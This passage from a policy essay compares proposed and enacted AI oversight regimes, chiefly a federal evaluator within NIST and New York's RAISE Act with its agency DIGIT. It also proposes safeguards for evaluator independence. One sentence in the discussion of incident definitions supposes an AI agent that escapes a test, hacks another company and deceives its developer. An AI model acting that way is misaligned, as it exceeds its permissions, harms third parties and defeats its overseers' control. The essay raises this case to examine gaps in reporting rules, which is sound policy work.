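The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the limit of 15 specialists, because he did not yet know the right number. Saxena reports that he said in September that the bill might join the other AI bills in a single package for a December vote.

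H.R. 9363 keeps the center in NIST and only allows the Secretary to study whether it should join another Commerce agency or become one itself. The Great American AI Act draft would have made such a move, but its licensing provisions are now in the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan may advance her revision of that bill without Obernolte. A move within Commerce could raise the evaluator's rank, but it would leave the same Secretary in charge and the conflict between evaluation and promotion unresolved.

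Another bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, takes a different approach to independence. It would set up a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not regulate anyone, but it would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases and would need a majority vote to open one. A president would find it harder to steer several members voting under published rules than one director without a fixed term. But the board would investigate incidents after they happened and would not replace an evaluator.

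New York is ahead of Congress. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). From January, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send DIGIT a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

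The state divides the work among three bodies. DIGIT makes rules, receives reports and can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register properly. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and announced a special AI unit on 17 November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who wanted to protect a developer could not simply order the enforcement unit to stop. But DIGIT decides whether to pass its confidential reports to the attorney general, and DIGIT's head answers to the governor's superintendent of financial services.

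DIGIT will know less about models than CAISSI does. The law requires developers to send documents, not models, so the Binghamton centre will probably need developers' consent to test anything unreleased. Before the bill became law, legislators removed a duty to use outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that escaped from a test and hacked another company might therefore go unreported, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. DIGIT can use its rule-making power to ask developers for more information.

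Because the office sits inside a financial regulator, it could share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. This would help smaller states that cannot build their own secure system. The main threat to the office is federal action. The original federal draft would have replaced New York's safety law, though Trahan's revision might leave it in place. A December 2025 executive order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

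### Safeguards for the evaluator

Four legal safeguards would protect an evaluator in any of these places: a duty to publish, a fixed term for its head, protected funding and rights of appeal.

The duty to publish would have made the most difference to CAISSI. A statute could require a public summary within 60 days of a model's release, with dangerous details in a classified annex for Congress. If an unrepaired flaw justified a longer delay, the evaluator would have to say that it was withholding something and when it expected to publish. The developer could correct factual errors and attach a reply, but could not veto the findings. A register of completed evaluations, listing dates and developers, would show at once if reports had stopped. Until such a law exists, the incoming Democratic majorities can use their committees to demand the unpublished reports.

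A director's six-year term would span at least one presidential election. The Supreme Court's 2020 ruling left some room to protect lesser officials from dismissal if they have limited duties and no power to make policy, and the head of an evaluator without enforcement powers might qualify. Congress could also require written reasons before a dismissal, but this protection is weaker. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, without the notice that the law requires. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued.

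New York offers the better funding example. Large developers there pay a proportionate share of the cost of administering their disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If five developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, a $100 million evaluator would cost them 0.05 per cent of that revenue. The law should fix the formula, so that neither a minister nor a company can threaten to withhold the money after a bad report. H.R. 9363 would instead have Congress set the amount each year.

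Appeal rights matter most if the body, or an official relying on its findings, can suspend a model. Anthropic had no hearing before the June export controls. New York requires notice and a hearing before DIGIT can impose its daily fine. If a developer appeals a suspension, a panel of a lawyer and two testers from outside the evaluator could repeat the disputed test and decide the appeal within ten working days. The suspension would stay in force until the panel rules, because a developer could otherwise keep a dangerous model on sale by appealing.
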